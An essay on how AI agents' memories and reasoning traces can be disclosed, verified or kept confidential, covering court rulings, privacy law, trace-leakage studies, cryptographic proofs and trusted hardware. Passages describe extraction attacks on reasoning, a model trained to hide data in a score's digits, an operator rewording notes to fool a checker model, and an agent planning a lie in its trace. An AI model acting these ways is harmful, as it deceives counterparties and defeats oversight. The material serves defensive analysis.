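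The duty does not apply if the principal consents to disclosure. The commentary also lets an agent report that the principal is committing or about to commit a crime, or warn someone whom the crime would harm. If the hotel had told its agent to pay with a stolen card, the duty would not stop the agent from reporting that instruction.

Bargaining secrets also become less sensitive over time. The ceiling matters most before the two sides agree on a price, and afterwards it matters mainly for the next order. A hotel that refuses to show its configuration while bargaining in February might reasonably agree to show it in a dispute in June.

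### Legal privilege

Privilege is much stronger than ordinary confidentiality, because a court will usually respect it even when the material is relevant, but it is easy to lose. Suppose the hotel's manager asks the agent whether the hotel can get out of a contract with a laundry, and the agent saves a note on the weak points in the hotel's case. In a US lawsuit, the laundry might well get to read that note.

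The leading ruling is *United States v. Heppner* (2026), by Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned that he was the target of an investigation and then used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which his lawyers hadn't asked him to do. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents. Heppner claimed both attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation.

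Rakoff rejected both claims. Claude is not a lawyer, and he thought that alone defeated the claim of privilege. The conversations weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, but he had acted on his own initiative and Claude disclaims giving such advice. The documents weren't work product because his lawyers had neither requested them nor put their strategy into them. Sending them to the lawyers later made no difference. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed anything his lawyers told him into Claude, he had waived privilege over it.

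Other trial courts have been more protective. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a plaintiff without a lawyer had not waived work-product protection by using generative AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons". Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) groups a third case, *Morgan v. V2X*, with *Gilbarco*. The rulings may differ partly because the federal rule for civil cases expressly covers material that a party prepares for itself, whereas Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. None of these rulings binds other courts.

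Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's decision flawed and suggest that, by its logic, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision. If a model is an interlocutor, typing a secret into it is more like telling someone than like taking notes. The comparison seems weaker for an operator whose contract forbids the developer to keep or read anything. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* notes that Rakoff didn't address whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether any human at Anthropic would have reviewed his material. But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also applies to some business services,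 and recommends that lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters.

Rakoff left open a different result if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional who acts as a lawyer's agent. So the hotel would do well to keep legal questions out of its purchasing agent's memory and have its lawyer direct any such work in a separate system. Separation also helps the hotel share the purchasing agent's records without including privileged notes, since voluntarily showing those to an outsider usually waives the privilege.

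Even lawyers' use of AI can produce records they have to disclose. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a US district judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for the expert were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete set of the prompts.

### When a court orders the logs

Records that aren't privileged may still be private, and a US court then weighs privacy against relevance and cost. The most important example so far is the copyright litigation that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the history. The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead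 to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works.

Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and District Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. They relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that restricts what the recipients may do with them. Stein found that the law didn't require the least burdensome form of disclosure. He also gave users' privacy less weight than in an earlier case about secret wiretaps, because the users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations.

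OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe the publishers' work. That December, it described the order as one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a US district court had ever required. Its best argument was that its users had no stake in the case and no opportunity to defend their information, a complaint it made in a filing quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*.

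But a party that searches its own records also controls what the other side finds. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and had concealed for two years that it had tools to search their content. Although this is an accusation and not a finding, it shows why a requester might refuse an extract that the holder has selected. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 brief relies on an expert who found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The irrelevant conversations were useful to OpenAI because that rate can't be calculated from the 24 alone.

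The same magistrate judge had earlier refused to make the New York Times produce its own employees' AI logs. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, explains that the court found the logs irrelevant to the central issue and the cost disproportionate in any case. Lawyers would have had to check over 80,000 entries for privilege, which the court estimated would take more than 1,300 hours (about a minute per entry) and cost upwards of $1 million. A busy agent could produce that many entries fairly quickly, so an operator that mixes legal work with other work may face a large review bill even if it wins most privilege disputes.

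A court may also make logs public. Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, reports on lawsuits by victims of a mass shooting in British Columbia, their families and the provincial government. A California judge ordered the release of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT over the objections of OpenAI and its chief executive.

These cases mean that the hotel can't rely on an operator's promise of confidentiality if a court orders disclosure. The logs of the operator's agent could become evidence in a lawsuit between the developer and someone the hotel doesn't know. Records the operator has already deleted under an ordinary retention policy are safer, but once it expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting them.

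### People who never agreed to be in the memory

The head housekeeper didn't choose to be in an agent's memory and may not know that she is. Those who negotiate the terms of disclosure have to look after the interests of people in her position, who can't negotiate for themselves.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Who passes a fact to whom, and on what terms, therefore matters more than whether the fact is "public" or "private". In its later form, the theory describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle (the terms of the flow). Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

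Suppose Priya uses an AI assistant to look for a flat to share with her brother. Last year the assistant arranged his hospital visits, and its memory records that he has epilepsy. A letting agency's AI agent now asks for the log of the flat search, to check that Priya has been honest about how many people will live in the flat. The log contains the diagnosis because the assistant retrieved it from memory before ruling out flats with steep stairs.

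The brother told Priya about his epilepsy so that she could help him. If the log went to the agency, it would still contain health information about him, but a software agent would be sending it to a business to help Priya get a flat. He never agreed to that, and Priya can't agree on his behalf.

The case is hard because the agency can reasonably ask who will live in the flat, and the brother will be one of the tenants' household. He may want the landlord to know that he needs a ground-floor flat. Deleting the word "epilepsy" from the log wouldn't be enough, because a search limited to ground-floor flats near a neurology clinic would still reveal much about his condition. A statement that two adults will live in the flat would answer the agency's question without disclosing the log, and the brother could add whatever he liked about his needs.

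Data protection law in the UK and the EU leads to much the same result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and the agency could perhaps rely on its legitimate interest in checking applicants. But using health data must also meet one of a separate list of conditions, which doesn't include legitimate interest. One of those conditions is explicit consent, which would have to come from the brother. Another is necessity for a legal claim, so a court case about the tenancy could justify a disclosure that the application didn't. The regulation also limits data to what the purpose requires, and the agency doesn't need a diagnosis to count the occupants.

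Priya herself may be exempt from these rules, since they don't apply to purely personal or household activity, but the company that runs her assistant and the letting agency are not exempt. The brother would have less protection in the US, where HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, and wouldn't normally cover a personal assistant.

Nissenbaum's theory is less helpful where no norms exist yet. There is hardly any custom about what one software agent may ask of another, and if letting agencies demanded logs for long enough, people might come to expect it. For now, comparing software agents with people seems a better guide. A human letting agent may ask an applicant how many people will live in a flat, but may not ask to read the applicant's diary to check the answer.

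The mill, by contrast, is a company, so data protection law doesn't cover its offer of £7.20, and it has to rely on the hotel's promise of confidentiality. The hotel might break such a promise by letting an agent read the records, even before anyone asks for them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which the defendant, Alan Tillman, had to certify safeguards in writing before he submitted Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool. He gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to the folder on his hard drive where he kept the files, and argued that he had uploaded nothing. In December 2026 the magistrate judge ruled that granting access was submission. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb the expenses of the sanctions motion.

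The ruling depends on the wording of one protective order, and a district judge could still overturn it. But Tillman also told Airbnb that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems", and most operators that rent a commercial model could say the same. A supplier that makes offers in confidence should therefore state whether the buyer's agent may store them, rather than assume that a general promise of secrecy covers storage.

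### How much private data ends up in a reasoning trace

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of telling agents to leave private details out of their reasoning. It tested 13 open models as personal assistants, most thoroughly with 20 invented user profiles. Each profile had 26 items, such as the user's age or a health condition, and each item came up in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment, for a total of 4,160 cases. The model had to decide whether to share the item, and was told to write placeholders such as "<name>" in its reasoning in place of the real data.

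Most of the reasoning models used a placeholder in fewer than 1% of their traces, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5%. Real private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. The researchers examined 100 leaking traces by hand and found mostly simple recollection. For example, a model asked about the user's age wrote it down before considering whether to reveal it. The test makes this likely because it asks about one item at a time. An agent buying towels has less reason to mention someone's age in its reasoning, but it has a strong reason to mention a competing price.

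When the researchers raised the length of the reasoning trace from 175 to 1,050 tokens in three models, the share of final answers without a leak rose by almost 10 percentage points, but the share of traces that contained private data rose by about 12. An agent that thinks carefully about confidentiality may therefore be safer to talk to but have a more sensitive trace.

Keeping the reasoning trace private doesn't fully prevent leaks. On average, models let some reasoning slip into the final answer about 5.5% of the time. In 24.7% of cases, a short instruction at the end of the prompt, asking the model to repeat its reasoning, extracted at least one more private item than a similar attack on the system prompt. In about 11% of the leaking answers the researchers examined, there was no attack, and the model shared the data simply because someone asked. The supplier's sales agent might learn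 the mill's price just by asking.

A later test looked at records about third parties. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Turning on reasoning in one small model, Qwen3 8B, reduced leaks in its answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked somewhere. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning again made no significant difference. The larger of two Gemma 4 models did much better, and exposed records in only 3% of replies. Even this adds up over a long job. If an agent reasons 20 times and each trace has an independent 3% chance of exposing a record, the chance that at least one does is

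1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

These tests deliberately make confidentiality hard to keep, and Green and colleagues left out the commercial models because their raw traces aren't available. The percentages could be much lower for a current commercial agent in ordinary use, but they would have to be very low before anyone could treat a set of raw traces as free of personal data.

Removing the data is more promising, but the timing matters. Green and colleagues replaced every private item in the trace before the model wrote its answer. The models then leaked slightly less, but the proportion of appropriate items they shared fell by about 8 percentage points on average. An operator that redacts a saved trace after the job avoids this problem because the agent has already acted. The operator still has to search thoroughly. Most models in the 2026 test reasoned in English and sometimes translated German,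 French or Italian records, so a filter that looks for the original words would miss the translations. Redaction can also remove evidence that a counterparty needs. If the mill wants to know whether the agent used its £7.20 offer, a trace with all supplier prices blacked out won't help.

### Why developers hide raw reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers at most summaries of a model's reasoning, partly for safety and partly for commercial reasons. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, written at the time of OpenAI's o3 model, gives two main reasons for OpenAI's choice. The company wanted to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look good, and without that training the text isn't always fit to show customers. It also wanted to keep its lead over competitors and prevent distillation. Anthropic's older guide for developers says the company uses summaries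 to prevent misuse.

Distillation works because a student model can learn far more from a trace than from an answer. Trained on the whole trace, it learns to produce the steps that led to "£6.80", not just the number. The developer's risk depends on how many traces get out, and a small number can be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained s1, one of the models Green and colleagues later tested, on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Gemini model. A marketplace that collected the trace of every order would have that many within days, but an investigator who reads the trace of one disputed order learns almost nothing about how to build a model.

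Trade-secret law also affects how traces can be disclosed. In the US and the UK, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer would therefore lose protection by publishing traces, but normally not by showing them to an auditor under a duty of confidence. The developer can also choose to give up this protection, as DeepSeek did when it showed all users the full reasoning of its R1 model.

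### When secrecy should not be the last word

A developer or operator that would be embarrassed by its records has a strong incentive to call them trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), treat this as a familiar problem in economics, in which someone who acts for others uses their greater knowledge to serve themselves. In their analysis, the companies that build or run decision-making systems act, imperfectly, for the public. These companies usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the system or that people would game it to get good results they don't deserve. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both can happen, but argue that nobody should take either claim at face value.

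Under their test, an outsider first looks at how often a system's decisions are wrong, in which direction, and for whom. If the errors fall much more heavily on some social groups than on others, or mostly go one way, there is a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. The burden of proof then shifts from the outsider to the company, which has to justify keeping its secret.

Suppose the letting agency's system screens 2,000 applicants and makes 100 errors, rejecting 90 people who would have paid their rent and accepting ten who don't. Nearly all the errors hurt applicants rather than the landlord. The imbalance might have an innocent explanation, which the agency could offer, but under the test it couldn't refuse a request for information merely by invoking trade secrecy.

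The numbers are hard to get because the agency finds out which of its tenants fail to pay, but nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have paid. An auditor would have to estimate this, for example from applicants whom the agency turned down and another landlord accepted. The test also needs many comparable decisions, since one suspicious order can't reveal a pattern of errors. It therefore suits a platform or letting agency better than a single hotel that buys towels a few times a year.

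Cofone and Strandburg's other proposal is easier to apply to agents. They argue that much less secrecy is justifiable once disclosure can be staged, partial, made through an intermediary or different for each audience. Even where the fear of copying or gaming is genuine, they think a regulator can ordinarily require disclosure of the training data's characteristics and the key design parameters. OpenAI's reasons for hiding raw reasoning also apply more strongly to some audiences than others. The risk of distillation is a good reason not to give a competitor thousands of traces, and the risk of training models to look innocent is a good reason not to let customers choose agents by their traces. But neither is a strong reason to refuse an auditor who reads 50 traces in confidence and whose findings are not used in training.

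## Answering a question about an agent without handing over its records

A requester often needs only one fact from an agent's records. For example, before agreeing a price, the linen supplier may want to know whether anyone has told the hotel's agent to lie to it. The answer is yes or no, but finding it means searching a memory that also holds the mill's price and the head housekeeper's sick leave.

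In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term structured transparency for arranging an information flow so that it serves an agreed use and no other. Much older practices have the same aim. A secret ballot tells the public how many votes each candidate got but not how anyone voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. The framework covers how to enforce a flow but not who ought to learn what, and Trask and colleagues warn that the same tools could help someone use private data to manipulate people.

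### Five requirements for one answer

Say the supplier asks, "Does this agent's memory contain an instruction to deceive me?" The framework has five components, and each requires something different of the answer:

| Component | General meaning | For the supplier's question |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information can't read it | The check runs without showing the notes to the supplier or to whoever operates the check |
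| Output privacy | The recipient can't work back from the result to the information behind it | The supplier learns "yes" or "no" and can't infer the mill's price |
| Input verification | The recipient can confirm where the information came from | The notes are the whole memory of the agent that is bargaining, not a cleaned-up copy |
| Output verification | The recipient can confirm how the result came about | The agreed check ran over every note |
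| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the flow will keep to its agreed use | Neither side can change the question, or repeat it, without the other's consent |

Trask and colleagues compare these to posting a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving secrets out of the letter provides output privacy. The signature and wax seal provide verification, and a safe with a combination lock governs the flow of information.

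Privacy conflicts with verification, because the hotel would protect its notes best by just saying "no", while the supplier could check that answer best by reading every note. The two sides also have to agree on what "deceive" means. The agent bid £6.80 when it could have paid £9, which most traders would call bargaining. They might agree to ask, "Does any note contain an instruction to state something false to a seller?"

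### Why the relevant sentence is hard to extract

If the hotel handed over the notes, nothing technical would stop the supplier from keeping them or passing them on. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem. Their bundling problem is that one fact is often hard to share without others. A barman who checks a driving licence only needs to know the customer's age but sees everything else on the card, and a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, which is that a recipient can't tell whether the holder altered the information before sending it. A trusted intermediary could read everything and report only the answer, but this creates the recursive oversight problem, because the intermediary would then know more than anyone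 else and someone would have to watch it.

Bundling is especially bad in a reasoning trace. Suppose the agent told the supplier that the hotel could wait until April for its towels. In the trace, the agent had reasoned that a supplier who knew about the reopening on 1 March would hold out for a higher price, so it should say April. The supplier can't recognise the lie from the trace without also learning about the reopening, which the hotel wants to hide while it bargains. Trask and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with medical scans, where removing personal information can destroy information a cancer researcher needs.

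A trace may also contain secrets that appear in no other record. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 cases in which an agent could piece together a sensitive conclusion from fragments of information, and some of these conclusions appeared only in the trace. The hotel's agent might infer from two cancelled orders and a late payment that the hotel is short of money, and write this only in its trace. Someone using a list of the hotel's known secrets to redact the trace would have no reason to look for that inference.

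### Signed statements and redacted extracts

The easiest way to answer the supplier is with a signed statement. The operator writes that none of the agent's notes contains an instruction to tell a seller anything false, then adds a digital signature computed from the text and a private key. Signing takes almost no work, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature to confirm who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since.

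A signature doesn't prove that a statement is true, so its value depends on what the signer knows and stands to lose. A bank's signature under "this account can pay £4,680" is good evidence, because the bank can see the balance and gains little by lying. The signature of an agent's operator is weaker evidence, because the operator wants the sale to go through and may never have read the agent's notes. Still, if the operator signs a false statement, that would help the supplier in a later lawsuit.

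A redacted extract shows some of the original text, and the operator can deal with the edit problem cheaply by using hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. For a log with four entries, the operator hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d, and then computes

top = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) ),

where H is the hash function. It deposits this top hash with the marketplace when the order closes. If the supplier later needs the third entry, the operator hands over that entry together with d and H(a, b). The supplier can then recompute the top hash and compare it with the deposited one. For a log of a million entries, it would need only 20 extra hashes.

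In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) use this structure, called a Merkle tree, to let several parties check their own results without seeing each other's. They add random text to each entry before hashing it. Without that text, the supplier could hash every plausible price ceiling and look for a match.

The hashes prove that the entry was in the log when the order closed and that nobody has edited it since. But they don't reveal what the hidden entries contain, so an extract is much more useful to the mill, which wants to see one disputed message, than to the supplier.

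### Proving that a budget covers a price

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else. Suppose that the hotel has set aside £5,000 for towels and wants to show that this covers the price of £4,680. One standard method works like this:

1. The hotel's bank takes the budget b and a secret random number r, and signs the commitment C = gᵇhʳ. Here g and h are public numbers whose relationship nobody knows, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The random number hides b, and the hotel can't later pretend that C contains a different budget. The bank gives r to the hotel.
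2. The supplier divides C by gᵖ, where p is the price. The result, gᵇ⁻ᵖhʳ, is a commitment to the money that would be left over.
3. The hotel writes the leftover £320 in binary, as 256 + 64. It makes a separate commitment to each of 13 binary digits and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 without showing which.
4. The supplier checks that these commitments combine to give the one from step 2. Thirteen binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 8,191, so the leftover can't be negative.

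If the budget were £4,000, the leftover would be −£680, which no choice of digits can produce. The whole exchange takes an ordinary computer well under a second. The supplier learns that the budget is at least £4,680, but not that it is £5,000.

Without the bank's signature the proof would be worthless, because the hotel could commit to any number. The proof also doesn't reserve the money, so the hotel could use the same £5,000 to reassure other suppliers.

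The question about deception is much harder, because no formula separates a deceptive instruction from an innocent one. The operator could instead prove that a particular language model, given the memory and the question, output "no". *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce.

The time needed to produce a proof has been falling. *DiFR* (2025) cites 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A model needs a new pass for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take weeks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the same system on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports about 131 seconds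 for the operations its proof covers when a 13-billion-parameter model reads 512 tokens.

A one-word verdict needs only about one pass, but long inputs make that pass slow. For models of one to two billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* reports 41 to 59 seconds per pass, more than half of it spent on one step of attention, the part of the network that relates every token to the others. The computation for attention grows with the square of the input's length, so if that step takes 30 seconds for 512 tokens, roughly a page, it would take over three hours for the hotel's 10,000-token order. A model that small would also be poor at detecting deception, and the proof would show only that it output "no", without showing whether that answer was correct.

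### A neutral model that reads everything

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a language model as the trusted intermediary. The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, what may go in and what may come out. In the supplier's case, the agent's whole memory would go in, and only "YES" or "NO" could come out. In one of their examples, the model reads a business's code and database and gives a regulator a one-word answer on whether the business stores passwords unencrypted.

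Shumailov and colleagues call this a trusted capable model environment. The intermediary model must keep nothing it reads from one job to the next, which eases the recursive oversight problem. Both sides must be able to verify the model, the prompt and the limits on input and output, which in practice means running the check inside a TEE. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. They concede that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, partly because ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove the answer is correct.

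Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An answer took 2 to 3 seconds. Checking it for secrets with a second model added about 9 seconds, and rewriting it, if needed, added another 29. Signing the evidence of what ran added at most 0.13% to the running time in their question-answering test. By comparison, they cite about five minutes per token for a cryptographic method that hides the data from the computers processing it.

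A model running in secure hardware can still reveal in its answers what it has read. When Duddu and He attacked the unprotected models with questions designed to extract secrets from a document, two of the three leaked something every time and the third did so in 59% of cases. Extra training and the second model reduced this to 3% or less. Duddu and He also made every answer take the same time to generate, because the timing could otherwise reveal something to an observer. If the model can output only "YES" or "NO", careless wording is much less of a risk to the hotel.

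The model's verdict may still be wrong. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are far more capable, but ordinary code is still better suited to this kind of task. In *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), small models read people's purchase histories, and the best of them found the highest price in a list of 50 purchases 83% of the time, whereas a few lines of code would always find it. It makes sense to check the hotel's budget with a program or a zero-knowledge proof and keep the model for questions that require reading.

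In the πCreds system, the model's TEE fetches records directly from a bank or shop, so the person they describe can't edit them in transit. That person can still change the records at the source, for example by buying more things. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with a model that rated shoppers' knowledge of electronics out of 10. Its ratings were normally within about 0.45 points of the nearest rating by three leading models. Adding up to $20 of carefully chosen purchases raised the average error to 1.24 points, and adding up to $100 raised it to 1.75.

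The hotel's operator could manipulate the verdict for less than that, because it controls the memory and can reword a note for free. Shumailov and colleagues point out that full verification in a TEE effectively requires an open model, which also lets an attacker look for inputs that fool it. A dishonest operator could therefore try different wordings on its own computer until the model answered "NO", and perhaps settle on "be relaxed about dates with sellers".

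The supplier might also cheat if it provided the model. Breckenridge and colleagues trained a model to hide the shopper's sex in the last digit of a score out of 100. When the score was confined to a plausible range, someone who knew the trick guessed the shopper's sex correctly 55% to 65% of the time, little better than chance. Without that restriction, the guesses were right at least 97% of the time. The researchers expect free-text explanations to leak more, which is another reason to allow only one word.

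A verdict also goes out of date. For software audits, πCreds ties the verdict to a hash of the code, so a user can check that the same code is running. An agent's memory changes whenever it saves a note, so the supplier would need a new verdict for each deal.

### When small answers add up

A one-word answer can reveal private information. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, the larger Gemma 4 model refused to reveal other people's records, but when users asked whether another person was born before them, it answered correctly in 96% of cases. A filter that searches for names and numbers would miss this leak, because "yes" contains neither.

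Repeated questions are worse. Take an agent that is buying a used camera for at most $700. The seller knows only that the maximum is a whole number of dollars, at least $0 and below $1,024. It may ask yes-or-no questions, and each answer comes with a flawless zero-knowledge proof:

| Question | Answer | Maximums still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least $512? | Yes | $512–$1,023 |
| At least $768? | No | $512–$767 |
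| At least $640? | Yes | $640–$767 |
| At least $704? | No | $640–$703 |
| At least $672? | Yes | $672–$703 |
| At least $688? | Yes | $688–$703 |
| At least $696? | Yes | $696–$703 |
| At least $700? | Yes | $700–$703 |
| At least $702? | No | $700–$701 |
| At least $701? | No | $700 |

Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so ten questions are always enough to find the buyer's secret among up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, even though the proofs work perfectly.

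A limit of three questions would leave the seller with a range of $128, and a limit of one would leave $512. The limit has to cover all questions about the secret, no matter who asks them, or ten sellers could ask one question each and pool the answers. But then a hostile seller could use up the allowed questions before an honest one arrived. If the checker instead answered only questions about multiples of $256, no number of questions would narrow the range below $256. But a seller asking $650 could then confirm only that the buyer can pay $512.

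Ordinary software should enforce these limits and check who is asking. In the *Red-Teaming* tests, a user logged in as one person claimed to be someone else's authorised representative, and Qwen3 8B handed over the record in 91% of such cases.

The checker's refusals can also reveal information. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a checker that replies "Denied" if a new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal something forbidden. Suppose the camera seller has narrowed the maximum to between $700 and $703 and asks whether it is at least $703. A "yes" would reveal the exact figure, while a "no" would leave three possibilities. If the checker refuses only when the true answer is "yes", the seller can infer from the refusal that the maximum is $703. The checker should therefore refuse whenever any possible answer would reveal the figure,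 even if the true answer would not. The seller can then predict the refusal from what it already knows, so it learns nothing from being refused.

Language models don't follow such a rule by default. When users asked Qwen3 32B whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, it refused for 75% of those who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. If one person in five has such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability from 20% to

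(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 43%.

### Problems nobody thought to ask about

All these methods reveal only the answer to the question asked. Perhaps a hotel manager left the agent a note to dispute every invoice after delivery, because small suppliers usually settle for 10% less. The note doesn't tell the agent to state anything false, so a competent and honest neutral model would answer "NO" to the agreed question, and the supplier would ship the towels and lose £468.

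The protection of the hotel's secrets has a similar gap. Duddu and He's second model screens answers for a list of protected details. In their tests, a tool compiled that list by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so it would not include a confidential price. Duddu and He acknowledge that they don't count leaks of secrets missing from the list, so the true leakage may be higher than they measured.

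The supplier could ask a broader question, such as whether the memory contains anything the supplier would object to. That should catch the note about invoices. But the supplier might also object to a £9 ceiling that the agent never mentioned, so a "YES" could mean almost anything, and the supplier would want to know the reason for it. Asking about a fixed list of harms, such as false statements, plans to withhold payment and passing the supplier's prices to rivals, would give a clearer answer but would miss any harm not on the list.

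To find a problem without knowing what kind it is, someone has to be able to explore freely and follow up anything odd. In Anthropic's test with the model that put chocolate into every recipe, no auditor would have started by asking about chocolate. A neutral model could search the hotel's records in the same open-ended way and send anything suspicious to an auditor rather than to the supplier. The auditor would then see some of the hotel's secrets, but only in the passages the model selected, and the supplier would be relying on the model to flag the note about invoices.

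## Checking an agent inside trusted hardware

Suppose a neutral model reads the agent's memory inside a TEE and finds no instruction to state anything false to a seller. The linen supplier receives only the word "NO" from a computer it has never seen. Remote attestation can show the supplier that the agreed model and prompt produced that word. It can also settle questions about the agent itself, such as whether the £5,000 approval rule is a check in the operator's program or only a sentence in the system prompt. But the supplier has to trust somebody at every step, and companies that sell this kind of protection have had problems in recent months.

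### From source code to encrypted session

The supplier and the operator first agree on a checking program whose source code both can read. One of them builds the program, turning the source into a file that a computer can run, and publishes a hash of the file as its fingerprint. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, points out that whoever builds the program could add something that isn't in the source. If the build is reproducible, anyone who repeats it gets an identical file, so the supplier can rule this out by building its own copy and comparing fingerprints. The supplier still has to trust whoever reviewed the source, as well as the compiler and libraries used in the build.

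When the operator starts the program, the TEE computes a hash of what it is loading, called the measurement. The supplier has to trust the maker of the hardware to measure correctly. It also has to know that the measurement leaves out anything the program reads later, such as the agent's notes, unless the program hashes that too and adds the result to its report.

The hardware then puts the measurement in a document and signs it with a private key that nobody should be able to extract. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, also include the value

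d = H(x, r),

where x is the input, r is the program's response and H is a hash function. This ties one answer to one question, so the operator can't attach the document to a different answer. The supplier has to trust that the signing key is still secret, because someone who had it could sign for any program on any computer.

The supplier's software then checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate, the measurement against the published fingerprint, and d against the question and answer it has seen. It should also check that the document contains the random number it sent with its request, since otherwise the operator could resend an old document. The list of acceptable fingerprints also has to be current. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may bring back a retired program with a known flaw, and its signature would still be genuine. A supplier that leaves these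 checks to a service has to trust that service. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Intel running the checking service, so if the processor is also Intel's, the same company makes the hardware and vouches for it.

The hotel's notes are still encrypted at this point. Their key is held in a key management service, a system that stores keys and controls who may use them. The program in the TEE creates a new key pair, and the public key goes into its signed document. The service checks the document, encrypts the notes' key with that public key and sends it to the program, so that only the program can decrypt it. The hotel has more at stake here than the supplier. It has to trust the service and everyone who can edit its rules, because an administrator could approve a second program and use it to read the notes.

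The supplier can use the same public key to open an encrypted session with the program, ask its question and get the answer. The operator's network carries the messages, but the operator can't read them. The supplier has to trust that the session's design leaves nothing important unencrypted. If the program runs a large model, most of the computation happens on a GPU, a separate chip. The protection then has to cover that chip and its connection to the main processor, and the supplier has to trust the GPU's maker as well.

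### Proving that a guardrail ran

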